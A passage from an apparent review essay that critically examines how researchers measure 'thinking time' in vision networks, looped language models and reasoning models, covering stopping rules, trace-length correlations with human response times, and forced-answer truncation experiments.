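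The measure of time is also questionable. The 2022 paper names FLOPs as its measure of time but plots accuracy against step number. The 2025 version defends step number by reporting its correlation with FLOPs, which was 0.96 for CNet, 0.94 for the recurrent network, 0.72 for MSDNet and 0.70 for SCAN. Subramanian and colleagues describe all four relationships as nearly linear. But any five increasing numbers have a correlation of at least about 0.71 with the numbers one to five. The relationships for MSDNet and SCAN are therefore about as far from linear as an increasing relationship can be, and nearly all of the increase in FLOPs must come in a single step. Their accuracy curves would look very different if plotted against FLOPs.

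SATBench was also designed to find out which network most resembles people, not whether noisy images take longer to process than clear ones. Answering the second question would require fitting the asymptote, rate and intercept for each noise level. The trial-by-trial human data are public, so other researchers could attempt this.

### Networks that choose when to answer

In other vision studies, the network runs until it is confident enough to answer. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, trained recurrent image classifiers to give an answer at every time step. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. The network stops at the first step t for which

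−Σ p(k, t) log p(k, t) < θ

Here p(k, t) is the probability of class k, averaged over the steps so far, and θ is the threshold.

Spoerer and colleagues compared the network's stopping times with how long 20 people took to judge whether each of 96 photographs showed something animate. They chose the θ that gave the highest correlation with human times, then tested it on other people and other photographs. A recurrent network trained on ecoset, an image collection meant to be closer to natural vision, predicted human times better than every feedforward network they tested. One of those was an "unrolled" copy of the recurrent network, which performed the same sequence of operations but had separate weights for each step.

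They concluded that the network takes longer on difficult images because those images need deeper computation, not because it has to average a weaker, noisier signal. RTNet, described in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024), does have to average a noisy signal. It uses an eight-layer image classifier whose weights vary at random. At each step, it draws new weights, runs the image through all eight layers, and adds the output for each class to a running total. It answers when one total reaches a threshold.

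A harder image makes RTNet run more steps, but each step uses the same eight layers, and none builds on an intermediate result from the previous step. The extra steps only average out the randomness in the weights. RTNet therefore resembles the diffusion model, in which poorer evidence takes longer to reach a boundary through the same process.

We can test whether extra steps do more than average out noise by using a network that has no internal noise. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* reports that such networks gained nothing from more time when the noise on an image stayed the same, whereas people take longer over such images. The recurrent network of Spoerer and colleagues has no internal noise either, yet its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose from 57.7 percent after the first pass to 64.4 percent after the full run.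 Its later steps must therefore do something other than average out noise in the weights, though some of the gain may come from combining several slightly different answers.

Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet, CNet, MSDNet and the recurrent network, which they call BLNet, with 60 people on handwritten digits covered in light or heavy noise. They trained 60 copies of each network from different random starting points and set the thresholds to match human accuracy. The table shows how many people and how many copies of each network took longer on the noisier digits.

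| | Slower on noisier digits |
|---|---|
| People | 60 of 60 |
| BLNet | 59 of 60 |
| RTNet | 58 of 60 |
| MSDNet | 36 of 60 |
| CNet | 23 of 60 |

With fixed deadlines, CNet resembled people most and the recurrent network least. When the networks chose when to answer, the recurrent network slowed down almost as consistently as people did, while CNet usually didn't slow down. The images and training also differed between the two studies, so how answers were timed may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a network can match people's accuracy at a deadline without matching when they choose to answer.

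In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024), Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues kept the visual processing fixed and let only the accumulation of evidence vary in length. They fitted a seven-layer network and an accumulator to the answers of 75 players of an online game. Players reported which way the central bird in a group faced while ignoring the others. They were slower when the other birds faced a different way, and the model reproduced this because evidence for the right answer accumulated more slowly.

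But the model did not reproduce the timing of errors. On these conflicting trials, people tended to be less accurate when they answered fast, while the model showed the opposite pattern. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model's visual processing does not change over time. If people first respond to the whole group and only later pick out the central bird, their fast answers would often be wrong. This later step would be extra computation in a stronger sense than slower accumulation, but the mismatch is only indirect evidence that it happens.

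Other researchers have proposed different ways to derive a reaction time from a network. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) uses subjective logic, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, to summarise how evidence accumulates during a run. The resulting measure tracked patterns in human reaction times on four tasks, including perceptual grouping and scene categorisation. *Empirically Identifying and Computationally Modeling the Brain–Behavior Relationship for Human Scene Categorization* follows Spoerer and colleagues and counts the time steps (or layers, in a feedforward network) needed to reach a set confidence.

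More recently, *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) extended the modelling of human response times to another type of network. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* reports two limits of RTNet. The network needs so much computation per trial that the researchers fitted its main settings to the average person instead of to each individual. It also changes its answer less often than people do when shown the same image again.

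### Why a longer run may not have been needed

A confidence threshold makes a network run longer on inputs for which its confidence stays low. The longer run follows from this stopping rule, so treating it as evidence that those inputs needed more computation is circular.

Suppose that at every step a network adds 1 to the score of its favoured class on a clear photograph and 0.25 on a blurred one. It stops when the score reaches 2, so it runs two steps on the clear photograph and eight on the blurred one. If the class that leads after the first step still leads after the eighth, the extra steps don't change any answers, including the wrong ones it gives on some blurred photographs.

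We can test whether the steps were needed by ignoring the threshold and stopping the network after the same number of steps on every photograph. The table compares two hypothetical networks.

| | Steps run under the threshold | Accuracy if stopped after 2 steps | Accuracy if stopped after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, clear photographs | 2 | 95% | 95% |
| Network A, blurred photographs | 8 | 70% | 70% |
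| Network B, clear photographs | 2 | 95% | 95% |
| Network B, blurred photographs | 8 | 70% | 90% |

Both networks run four times as long on blurred photographs, but only network B needs the extra steps. Network A makes more errors on blurred photographs however long it runs.

Plotting accuracy against how long a network ran on each photograph would be misleading. Both networks run longer on blurred photographs, so accuracy would seem to fall with more steps. Subramanian and colleagues give the same reason for making people answer at a beep.

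Spoerer and colleagues' results at fixed numbers of steps allow a rough estimate of how much the extra steps helped. Their recurrent network got 42.3 percent of ImageNet photographs wrong after the first pass and 35.6 percent wrong after the full run. The later steps therefore reduced the number of errors by about 16 percent, after subtracting any right answers they made wrong. A minority of the hard photographs needed more steps. Most of the rest look like ordinary errors because the available steps didn't help, though we can't rule out that a much longer run would have solved some of them.

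Another test compares the threshold with a fixed number of steps that uses the same amount of computation on average. A stopping rule can be more accurate in this comparison only if it gives extra steps to inputs that benefit more from them. When Spoerer and colleagues fixed the number of steps, the recurrent network was somewhat less accurate than a feedforward network that used the same amount of computation. With the confidence threshold, it was about as accurate as the feedforward network. So the threshold gave some of the extra steps to photographs that benefited from them, although the length of a single run can't show whether that photograph did.

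Agreement with human reaction times doesn't solve the problem, because people also take longer to answer when they are unsure. Spoerer and colleagues acknowledge that even a feedforward network with an added accumulator could predict slow answers from how close an image lies to the boundary between two classes. A stricter test would compare photographs on which the network ends up equally confident, much as Riccio and Maturo compared words with the same final probability.

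The threshold guarantees longer runs only on inputs the network is uncertain about, which may not be the difficult ones. Most copies of CNet made more errors on noisier digits but did not take longer on them, so they must often have been confident in wrong answers.

On some inputs, a network never reaches the threshold, so researchers have to decide what to record. In *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, networks judged the direction of moving dots, and each trial ended 500 ms after the motion began. If the network hadn't reached the threshold by then, the researchers recorded a reaction time of 600 ms. As with Hu and colleagues' time to decision, the network can then appear slower just because more trials ended undecided.

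### Language models that loop

Universal Transformers, an earlier design, reused the same layers and learned when to halt, according to *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025). Recurrent-depth language models revive this idea and are large enough to answer ordinary questions. Researchers have tried several stopping rules on them.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that can stop early without being specially trained to do so. It stops looping when the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those from the previous loop falls below 0.0005. The model stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios.

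Few people would call mathematics the easier subject for a language model. The rule measures how long the probabilities keep changing. They may settle quickly on a wrong answer or keep shifting between two phrasings of a right one. Comparing the subjects at fixed numbers of loops would show whether accuracy on the moral questions was still rising during those extra 3.5 steps.

A stopping rule can also be trained more directly on whether further computation helps. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the model runs up to four loops, and a small unit called a gate is trained to stop it when another loop would no longer reduce the model's prediction error. At an average of 2.5 loops, accuracy was 66 percent with this training and about 64 percent with a gate trained in a more standard way. The researchers also forced the model to stop after a fixed number of loops,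 from one to four. They report that most examples came close to their best performance after an intermediate number of loops, and only a minority needed all four.

*RecurTrace* (2026) compares learned stopping with a fixed number of loops. Its halting unit learns from examples that show whether more loops would have reduced the error. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, the model scored 56.9 percent with an average of 2.0 loops. The best fixed number of loops scored 2.2 points lower with the same amount of computation. CALM, an established method that stops when the model is confident, scored 54.1 percent with an average of 5.6 loops.

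CALM therefore ran almost three times as many loops as *RecurTrace* and got a worse result, as we would expect if many of the loops were unnecessary. The 2.2-point advantage over a fixed number of loops is better evidence for the extra-computation explanation, because the halting unit must have given more loops to questions that benefited from them. These were not necessarily the questions with the lowest accuracy, since a good halting unit would stop early on a hard question that the model can't solve at any depth.

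### One step of the problem per loop

It is easier to measure directly how much computation a problem needs when the number of steps is known in advance. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, used problems that list in scrambled order who passes a token to whom, such as Ben to Max, Max to Eve, and Eve to Kai. The model has to work out who has the token after, for example, three passes starting from Ben. Shapiro trained the middle 12 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small 24-layer language model, to run repeatedly. The first six and last six layers still run once.

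During training, Shapiro graded the answer after each loop, so that the model would learn to reach Max after one loop, Eve after two and Kai after three. He then trained it further on final answers alone. On problems with one to four passes, 97.7 percent of the answers after each loop were still the right intermediate name. When he forced extra loops, the model moved on to the next person in the chain in 93 percent of cases and stayed on the right answer in only one case out of 384.

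Here the harder problems need more loops. After two loops on a three-pass problem, the model has correctly found Eve and needs another loop to reach Kai. But Shapiro trained this behaviour step by step, so his result shows that a language model can work this way, not that models trained in the usual way do.

The same model both computes more and makes more errors on harder problems. In a version trained on chains of up to 12 passes, accuracy was 97.7 percent at 12 passes, 70.3 percent at 18 and 10.9 percent at 22, although the model always had as many loops as passes. If the later loops had been as reliable as the first 12, accuracy at 22 passes would have been about 96 percent. The extra loops let the model continue the chain, but loops beyond the 12 it had practised failed much more often.

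Shapiro also compared a looped model trained on up to eight passes with a copy of the same language model that he trained to write out its steps as text (a "scratchpad"). He measured how long each took to answer.

| Passes in the problem | Looped model | Written scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 ms | 2,288 ms |
| 4 | 92 ms | 2,288 ms |
| 8 | 176 ms | 2,284 ms |
| 14 | 302 ms | 2,284 ms |

The looped model's time grows with the length of the chain and the scratchpad model's doesn't, but neither column shows how much computation a problem needed. The looped model's time had to grow because Shapiro set the number of loops to match the number of passes, and each loop takes about 21 ms. The scratchpad model typically wrote 96 tokens, the fixed limit, whatever the problem. Models without loops had not learned to stop and often kept writing after a correct answer.

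Accuracy is more informative. The scratchpad model solved 127 of 128 problems with ten passes, 13 of 128 with eleven, and none with twelve or more. The looped model solved 53 percent of the problems with eleven to fourteen passes. Shapiro suggests that such a small model could not keep the longer texts coherent, but he did not test this. The two models also differed in their training, so we can't attribute the gap to looping alone.

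Extra loops can make the model less accurate on other tasks. When Shapiro forced an earlier version of the looped model to run eight loops on science questions, its right answers fell from 155 to 71. On the chains, too, one loop too many usually replaces the right name with the next one, so the model has to stop at the right loop.

Shapiro added a halting unit to the version trained on 12 passes, but the unit never learned when to stop. He tested it on 768 problems with one to twelve passes. Even after training on the correct number of loops, the unit chose that number only 9 percent of the time, barely better than chance. When trained with PonderNet, an older method that doesn't give the unit the correct number, it always chose the maximum. When Shapiro set the correct number of loops himself, the same model solved 98.8 percent of the problems.

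## Counting reasoning tokens as response time

Shapiro's halting unit never learned when to stop, but a reasoning model ends its own trace by writing a marker, and then gives its answer. Researchers use the number of tokens before the marker as the model's response time.

The number of reasoning tokens is a free response time, like that of a person who presses a key when ready, so it depends on the model's standard for stopping as well as on the work the question needs. Most studies compare token counts with human response times, which were usually free too. A high correlation could therefore mean that people and models need more steps for the same questions, or only that both take longer to settle on an answer to them.

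### Longer traces where people are slower

The current debate began with *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the length of a model's traces predicts how long people spend on reasoning problems. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, says the comparison covered seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and abstract patterns, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks, both for DeepSeek-R1.

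A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in response time between problems of the same kind. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on only seven tasks, which differ in much besides reasoning. For example, people can take in a sum at a glance, but an intuitive-reasoning problem is a short story, which takes longer to read.

In the experiment in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), reading took up a large part of people's response time. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. Participants had to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of 160 such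 questions, with no time limit.

Item length and response time had a correlation of 0.67, so a model that simply wrote more about longer items would have seemed to track human effort. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which compare only the parts of trace length and response time that prompt length does not predict. If a is the correlation between tokens and time, b between tokens and prompt length, and c between time and prompt length, then

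partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

With c at 0.67 and invented values of 0.60 for a and 0.50 for b, the partial correlation is 0.41.

After this correction, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 (Qwen3-32B) to 0.55 (GPT-OSS-120B). DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model that Arthur prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures come from one trace per question. When Arthur averaged 25 randomly sampled traces per question, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.41 to about 0.55, so a single token count is a noisy measure, like a single human response time.

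Arthur also checked whether wrong answers had produced the correlations. Using only people's correct answers, or only correct answers from both people and models, did not significantly change the result for any model. This is limited evidence, because DeepSeek-R1 got only 17 of the 160 questions wrong, so leaving out its failures hardly changes the data. People also did worse on those 17 questions, answering 48 percent correctly compared with 83 percent on the rest, as both explanations would predict.

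Davidson set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from people's answers. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, it has to depend on something else, such as the topic or the replies. In those cases, people took about 31 percent longer and the models wrote between 51 and 306 percent more tokens.

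For single decisions, the correlation between human response time and the model's reasoning token count was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over the decisions for each combination of slurs, which cancels most of the differences between individual people. The correlations were still 0.72 to 0.88 without the pairs that had identical slurs, so those pairs did not produce the whole effect.

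This is good evidence that the same change in a question lengthens both human decisions and model traces. It can't show whether harder choices produce more errors, because the choices have no correct answer. Davidson suggests that people and models consult more information when the slurs don't decide the choice, and summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces did mention replies and likes more often in those cases. Consulting more information would be extra computation, but the diffusion model also predicts slow choices between similar posts without any added step.

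The match between people's response times and models' reasoning tokens doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared the two on 50 items made of invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the results as a whole did not support a general correspondence.

### Mazes with a known number of steps

In all these studies, nobody knew how many steps a question really needed. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, chose a task where they could count them. They used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A\* keeps a list of the cells it has reached and repeatedly expands the one with the lowest value of

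f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the moves left, which here ignores walls. Expanding a cell means adding its open neighbours to the list. Palod and colleagues wrote out every operation as text, so the length of this log is proportional to the work A\* does.

They then trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters, starting from random weights, on 500,000 mazes with their logs and solutions. The model learned to write a log first and then a route. Wilson's algorithm generated all the training mazes, and the model found a correct route in 80 percent of 1,000 new mazes generated the same way. The table compares the length of the model's logs with the length of the true logs on this and other kinds of maze.

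| Type of maze | How it is made | Trace length and true log length |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson (used in training) | Random walks join up, erasing any loops they make | Visibly related |
| Kruskal | Walls between unconnected regions disappear at random, leaving many short dead ends | Loosely related in the pooled results |
| Depth-first search | A path runs on to a dead end, then backs up and branches, leaving long corridors | Loosely related in the pooled results |
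| Drunkard's walk | A random walk carves open chambers and loops out of solid wall | Unrelated |
| Searchformer style | Walls fill 30 to 50 percent of the cells at random | Unrelated |
| Free space | The inner grid has no walls | Very little relation |

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a maze is to the training mazes, and that even the match on Wilson mazes comes from approximate recall. The second claim goes further than the evidence. The Wilson test mazes were new, and a model that writes out a correct search log for a new maze is doing the search. It may have learned a version of A\* that works only on mazes like those in its training, in which case its traces on Wilson mazes would contain steps it needs, and its traces on other kinds of maze would show the procedure failing.

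The free-space result is hard to interpret because the model produced a valid route for only 5 of 100 problems, so the lengths mostly describe failed attempts. On some of the easiest problems, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. Free-space problems also take A\* more work than they appear to, because an open grid has many equally short routes. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, the goal is four moves away, but A\* expands all eight cells of the rectangle between start and goal. If the start and goal were at opposite corners of the 22-by-22 open area, it would expand all 484 cells.

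They also infer a weak correlation from the fact that almost none of the traces were as long as the true log. That doesn't follow, because a model that always wrote twice as much as A\* would never match the log's length, but its trace length would have a correlation of 1 with it.

The comparison between Wilson and Searchformer-style mazes is more convincing, because trace length is related to difficulty in one plot and not in the other. So trace length can follow difficulty on familiar problems and stop following it on unfamiliar ones. It is unclear how soon this happens in large reasoning models, which see far more varied problems and are also trained with rewards for correct answers, whereas this model only learned to copy logs.

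### What fills a long trace

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that models write longer traces for harder problems because their training examples did, whether or not they need the length. To test this, they varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks from the original comparison with people, and in one condition removed the traces altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. If the model can answer without its trace, most of those tokens were not necessary steps, however well their number matched human response times.

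Arthur's results suggest that some of the tokens are needed on harder questions. On the third of the questions that people found hardest, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy was 54 percent at a low effort setting and 69 percent at a high one. On the easiest third, the setting made no reliable difference.

Studies of arithmetic have produced conflicting evidence. Vankov and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 12 sums and found that it wrote about as many tokens for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, though people took longer on the double-digit sums. Hu and Wang tested two models on 168 problems, comparing subtraction with addition, sums that require carrying with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. The harder problems drew more tokens in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort, and in 15 of 16 at high effort.

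Hu and Wang count this as 47 out of 48, but the effort setting barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so the three sets of comparisons nearly repeat one another. A result of 16 out of 16 is still unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't rule out habit, since a model could easily learn to write more about three numbers than about two.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's traces, gives some evidence that habit doesn't fully explain the match with human response times. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which the distilled models still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match, the distilled models should have kept more of that correlation.

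Extra tokens are easier to attribute to habit when the task can't have required them. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more tokens, and was less accurate, when asked to square a number than when asked to add first and then square. The second task includes squaring, so squaring alone should not need more steps.

Other traces are long because the model keeps checking an answer it already has, or because it wanders after a failed attempt and never finds one. Checking and wandering can add the same number of tokens. Arthur found that always choosing the most probable next token sometimes sent models into loops of nearly identical reasoning. With this method, the standard deviation of GPT-OSS-20B's token counts was 2,801, compared with 224 under random sampling. The free-space traces that ran to 32,000 tokens without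 a valid route are clear cases of wandering.

Reasoning models often take longer when they are wrong. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which used exam questions in oral and maxillofacial surgery, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it answered incorrectly and 2.0 seconds when it answered correctly. The model may have kept trying after a failed attempt, or the questions it got wrong may have needed more steps.

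### How failures raise the average

Suppose a model correctly answers 95 of 100 easy questions and 70 of 100 hard ones. Every correct answer takes 400 tokens, and every wrong answer takes 1,600 because the model keeps trying after its first attempt fails. The average is 0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 1,600 = 460 tokens for the easy questions and 0.70 × 400 + 0.30 × 1,600 = 760 for the hard ones. The model uses 65 percent more tokens on the hard questions, even though its correct answers take the same number of tokens in both sets.

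Comparing only the correct answers fixes this, because both averages are then 400. It works less well if the model can guess. If the questions have two options and the model guesses whenever it hasn't found the answer after 1,600 tokens, half of its guesses will be correct. The accuracies in the table are still 95 and 70 percent.

| | 100 easy questions | 100 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Solved after 400 tokens | 90 | 40 |
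| Guessed correctly after 1,600 tokens | 5 | 30 |
| Guessed wrongly after 1,600 tokens | 5 | 30 |
| Average length, all answers | 520 | 1,120 |
| Average length, correct answers only | 463 | 914 |

The correct answers to hard questions are now almost twice as long, even though the model used 400 tokens on every question it actually solved. This matters for Arthur's comparison because those questions had two options, so some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Removing the wrong answers leaves those guesses in, though they were probably much rarer there than in this example, since the models got more than 80 percent of the questions right.

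Analyzing correct and incorrect answers separately can also hide a real delay, as it can with layers. Running each question many times and comparing its correct and incorrect traces would at least hold the question constant. If the correct traces were consistently shorter, failure would be a likely cause of the extra length in the incorrect ones.

Checking is a harder problem, because it lengthens correct traces too. If a model reaches the right answer to every question after 400 tokens, then uses another 300 to check the hard ones, its correct traces will average 400 tokens for easy questions and 700 for hard ones. To find out whether the model needed the last 300, an experimenter has to cut them off and ask for an answer.

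## Forcing an answer before the reasoning ends

To force an answer, the experimenter cuts the model's reasoning trace after t tokens, adds the marker that closes it, and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many values of t gives a curve of accuracy against tokens. This is the closest equivalent for reasoning models to the curves from deadline experiments with people.

The accuracy of forced answers will be flat over the last 300 tokens of a model's traces on hard questions if the model uses those tokens only to check its answers, and will still be rising if it needs them to reach the answers.

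When a trace ends before t, the experimenter should still count its final answer in the accuracy at t. Otherwise only the longest traces remain at large values of t, and since these tend to come from the hardest questions, accuracy will seem to fall even if no answer has changed.

### Cutting a trace and announcing a limit

If we cut off a trace after t tokens without warning the model, those tokens are exactly the ones it would have written anyway, but announcing a limit changes them. A model told to "use at most 200 tokens" may skip steps it would otherwise have written, or go straight to an answer. If it then does better than it does when an ordinary trace is cut off at 200 tokens, it has used the tokens differently, and we can't conclude that the ordinary process was finished by that point.

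Kou and colleagues used plain cuts and also an intermediate method, in which they stopped the trace at a token budget and added a sentence that the Qwen3 models use for this purpose, which mentions "the limited time by the user". This sentence introduced the limit only after the reasoning had stopped, but it could still affect the answer. They treat effort settings separately because these change the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning.

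### How the reading of "some" changes

They mainly asked how reasoning affects the inference from "some" to "not all". In a typical item, the model reads that somebody said "Some boys play" and decides whether that person thinks some of the boys don't play. A "yes" counts as the pragmatic reading and a "no" as the literal one. Both readings are legitimate, so the curve shows how often the model chooses the pragmatic one, not how accurate it is.

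The table gives the change for Qwen3-8B, in percentage points, compared with the same weights with reasoning switched off. At all three budgets, the sentence about limited time is used to force an answer.

| | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Complete trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" read as "not all" | +37.2 | +5.1 | −21.8 | −28.2 |
| "Or" read as "not both" | +4.0 | −15.2 | −31.3 | −36.4 |

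A little reasoning made the model much more likely to read "some" as "not all", and more reasoning made it much less likely.

The researchers also cut the model's complete traces at points from 0 to 2,048 tokens, using a larger set of 300 items for each word and leaving out the sentence about limited time. The pragmatic reading of "some" rose from 35.8 percent with an empty trace to 52.0 percent after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1 percent by the end. The initial rise of 16.2 points is less than half the 37.2-point rise in the table. The sentence about limited time may account for part of the difference. Leaving it out made little difference at 1,024 tokens, where the change was −24.4 points instead of −21.8, but it could matter more when the model has written very little. The items also differed, so the cuts without the sentence give the safer estimate of the effect of the first 128 tokens.

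The late fall was much more common across models than the early rise. Qwen3-32B had no early rise. Its rate of pragmatic readings of "some" had already fallen 17.2 points after 128 tokens, and it was down 56.7 points by the end. The rate for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also only fell. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose from 35.9 to 57.1 percent after 32 tokens and then dropped to zero. But its forced answers were often unusable, so the analysis dropped 1,163 of its traces and kept 637. If the dropped traces differ from the rest, the curve for the remaining traces may be misleading.

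Kou and colleagues compared 40 open models' answers with the most reasoning and the least. With the most reasoning, 30 models shifted significantly towards the literal reading of "some", "or" or both. Four shifted the other way, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only when the answers were "yes" and "no". OpenAI's GPT-5 also became more literal. DeepSeek-V4, which they counted separately, became more pragmatic. Switching its reasoning on raised the "not all" reading by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the Flash version.

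Some of these shifts reflect a changing preference for the word "yes". When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, the apparent pragmatic shift in Magistral-Small, one of the four exceptions, became a fall of 52.9 points. Qwen3-8B's result also reversed, with reasoning making it 22.7 points more pragmatic. The researchers then ran a version with three answer options and no "yes" or "no" labels that favoured either reading. Qwen3-8B's pragmatic reading of "some" still fell by 34.0 points, so a growing preference for "no" can't explain the whole fall.

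### A rise and fall in models and people

Bott and colleagues used pseudo-d′ to look for a rise followed by a fall in people, as a sign that one reading comes first and another replaces it. Their participants seemed to reach the logical reading of "some elephants are mammals" before the pragmatic one. Qwen3-8B's forced answers go in the opposite order. Kou and colleagues say their results fit the theory that "not all" arises by default and a later check cancels it. The human experiment counted against that theory.

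In one respect, the model's pattern is stronger evidence for two stages than the peak in pseudo-d′, which the control sentences alone could have produced. In Qwen3-8B, the share of "not all" answers itself rose above its starting level, which a single slow stage wouldn't produce. But the rise could still come from a temporary preference for "yes", because the three-option check covered only complete traces and no reasoning, not traces cut short.

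The average could also rise and fall without many individual traces doing so. Kou and colleagues therefore counted the traces whose forced answer was pragmatic at an early cut and whose final answer was literal. For "some" in Qwen3-8B, 67.4 percent fitted this pattern, while 31.4 percent were literal throughout. However, a trace needed only one pragmatic answer, at any of up to eight cuts, to count. If a model had an independent 10 percent chance of answering pragmatically at each of eight cuts, 57 percent of its traces would qualify by luck. Requiring pragmatic answers at two neighbouring cuts would be a stricter test.

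The forced answer is what the model outputs after reading an unfinished argument followed by a closing marker. Without the interruption, it might have written something quite different. Kou and colleagues caution that their curve is "an intervention on the trace, not a readout of a hidden interpretation", so it doesn't show that the model interprets "some" as "not all" at token 128 and later changes its mind. The model also doesn't just repeat the last thing in the trace. In one example they print, the trace breaks off after "maybe the answer is No", and the model answers yes.

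The experiment also can't be compared directly with the one on people, because the models gave the pragmatic reading of sentences like "some elephants are mammals" too rarely for a fall in its frequency to be seen. When Qwen3-8B could rate such a sentence completely right, a bit wrong or completely wrong, it gave the pragmatic reading 2.5 percent of the time without reasoning and never with it.

Qwen3-8B gave the literal reading about 64 percent of the time with an empty trace. The first 128 tokens of reasoning made that reading less common, and further reasoning made it more common. Part of the later increase therefore only reversed the initial drop, which makes the increase weaker support for the extra-computation explanation than it first appears.

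### Answers that come out too late

A forced answer can be wrong even when the model would usually reach the right one if it kept reasoning. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut reasoning traces from 500 mathematics problems at nine points, from 10 to 90 percent of their length, and tested each unfinished trace in two ways. First, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and took whatever the model wrote next. Second, they let the model continue reasoning from the same point eight times and counted the answer as recoverable if at least six continuations reached it.

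After the first 10 percent of the trace, Qwen3-32B's answer was recoverable on 70 percent of the problems, but the forced answer was right on only 34 percent. One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. Another was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2^x. The right answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of f. The model seems to have given whatever number it had reached.

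The wording of the request also affects accuracy. With five different wordings on 100 problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B's forced answers at the 10 percent mark ranged from 5 to 41 percent. Even the best wording stayed well below the 80 percent that free continuations achieved.

This is a problem for estimating the intercept, the point at which accuracy first rises above chance. Suppose a model works out the answers to hard questions after 300 tokens, but can give them when forced only after the trace has stated them, at token 900. A curve fitted to the forced answers will put the intercept at 900. If the trace states the answers to easy questions at token 500, the hard questions will seem to need 400 more tokens, even if the model worked out both sets of answers after 300.

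A constant lag would not affect the comparison, since it would shift both curves by the same amount. But the lag is probably longer for hard questions, because problems with more steps have more intermediate values that the model could give by mistake. Researchers could at least repeat the experiment with several wordings and distrust a delay that appears with only one.

The continuations may not give a better estimate. Wang and Zhu claim in their subtitle that models "know the answer before they can say it", but their own checks make this doubtful. The continuations from the 10 percent mark averaged 2,276 further tokens, which is slightly more than the original traces had left and enough to solve the problem again from the start. On problems the model could solve, a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for continuations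 from the 10 percent mark, so the first tenth of the trace contributed very little.

Wang and Zhu also replaced 30 percent of the tokens in the opening tenth of the trace with random ones, and the continuations' success fell by only 2.8 points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. But the model may have done the work afterwards, which would explain the result at least as easily. On harder science questions, longer portions of the trace helped more. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate was 78.3 percent when starting from scratch, 81.7 percent when continuing from a tenth of the trace, and 87.1 percent when continuing from half of it.

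A free continuation sets no limit on how much longer the model can reason. It can therefore make the answer seem available from the start, while a forced answer can make it seem available later than it was. The true intercept probably lies between the two estimates, which can be far apart. In a finer analysis of 50 problems, free continuations succeeded about 90 percent of the time whether they started 2 percent or 50 percent of the way through the trace. Over the same range, the accuracy of forced answers rose from 32 to 91 percent.

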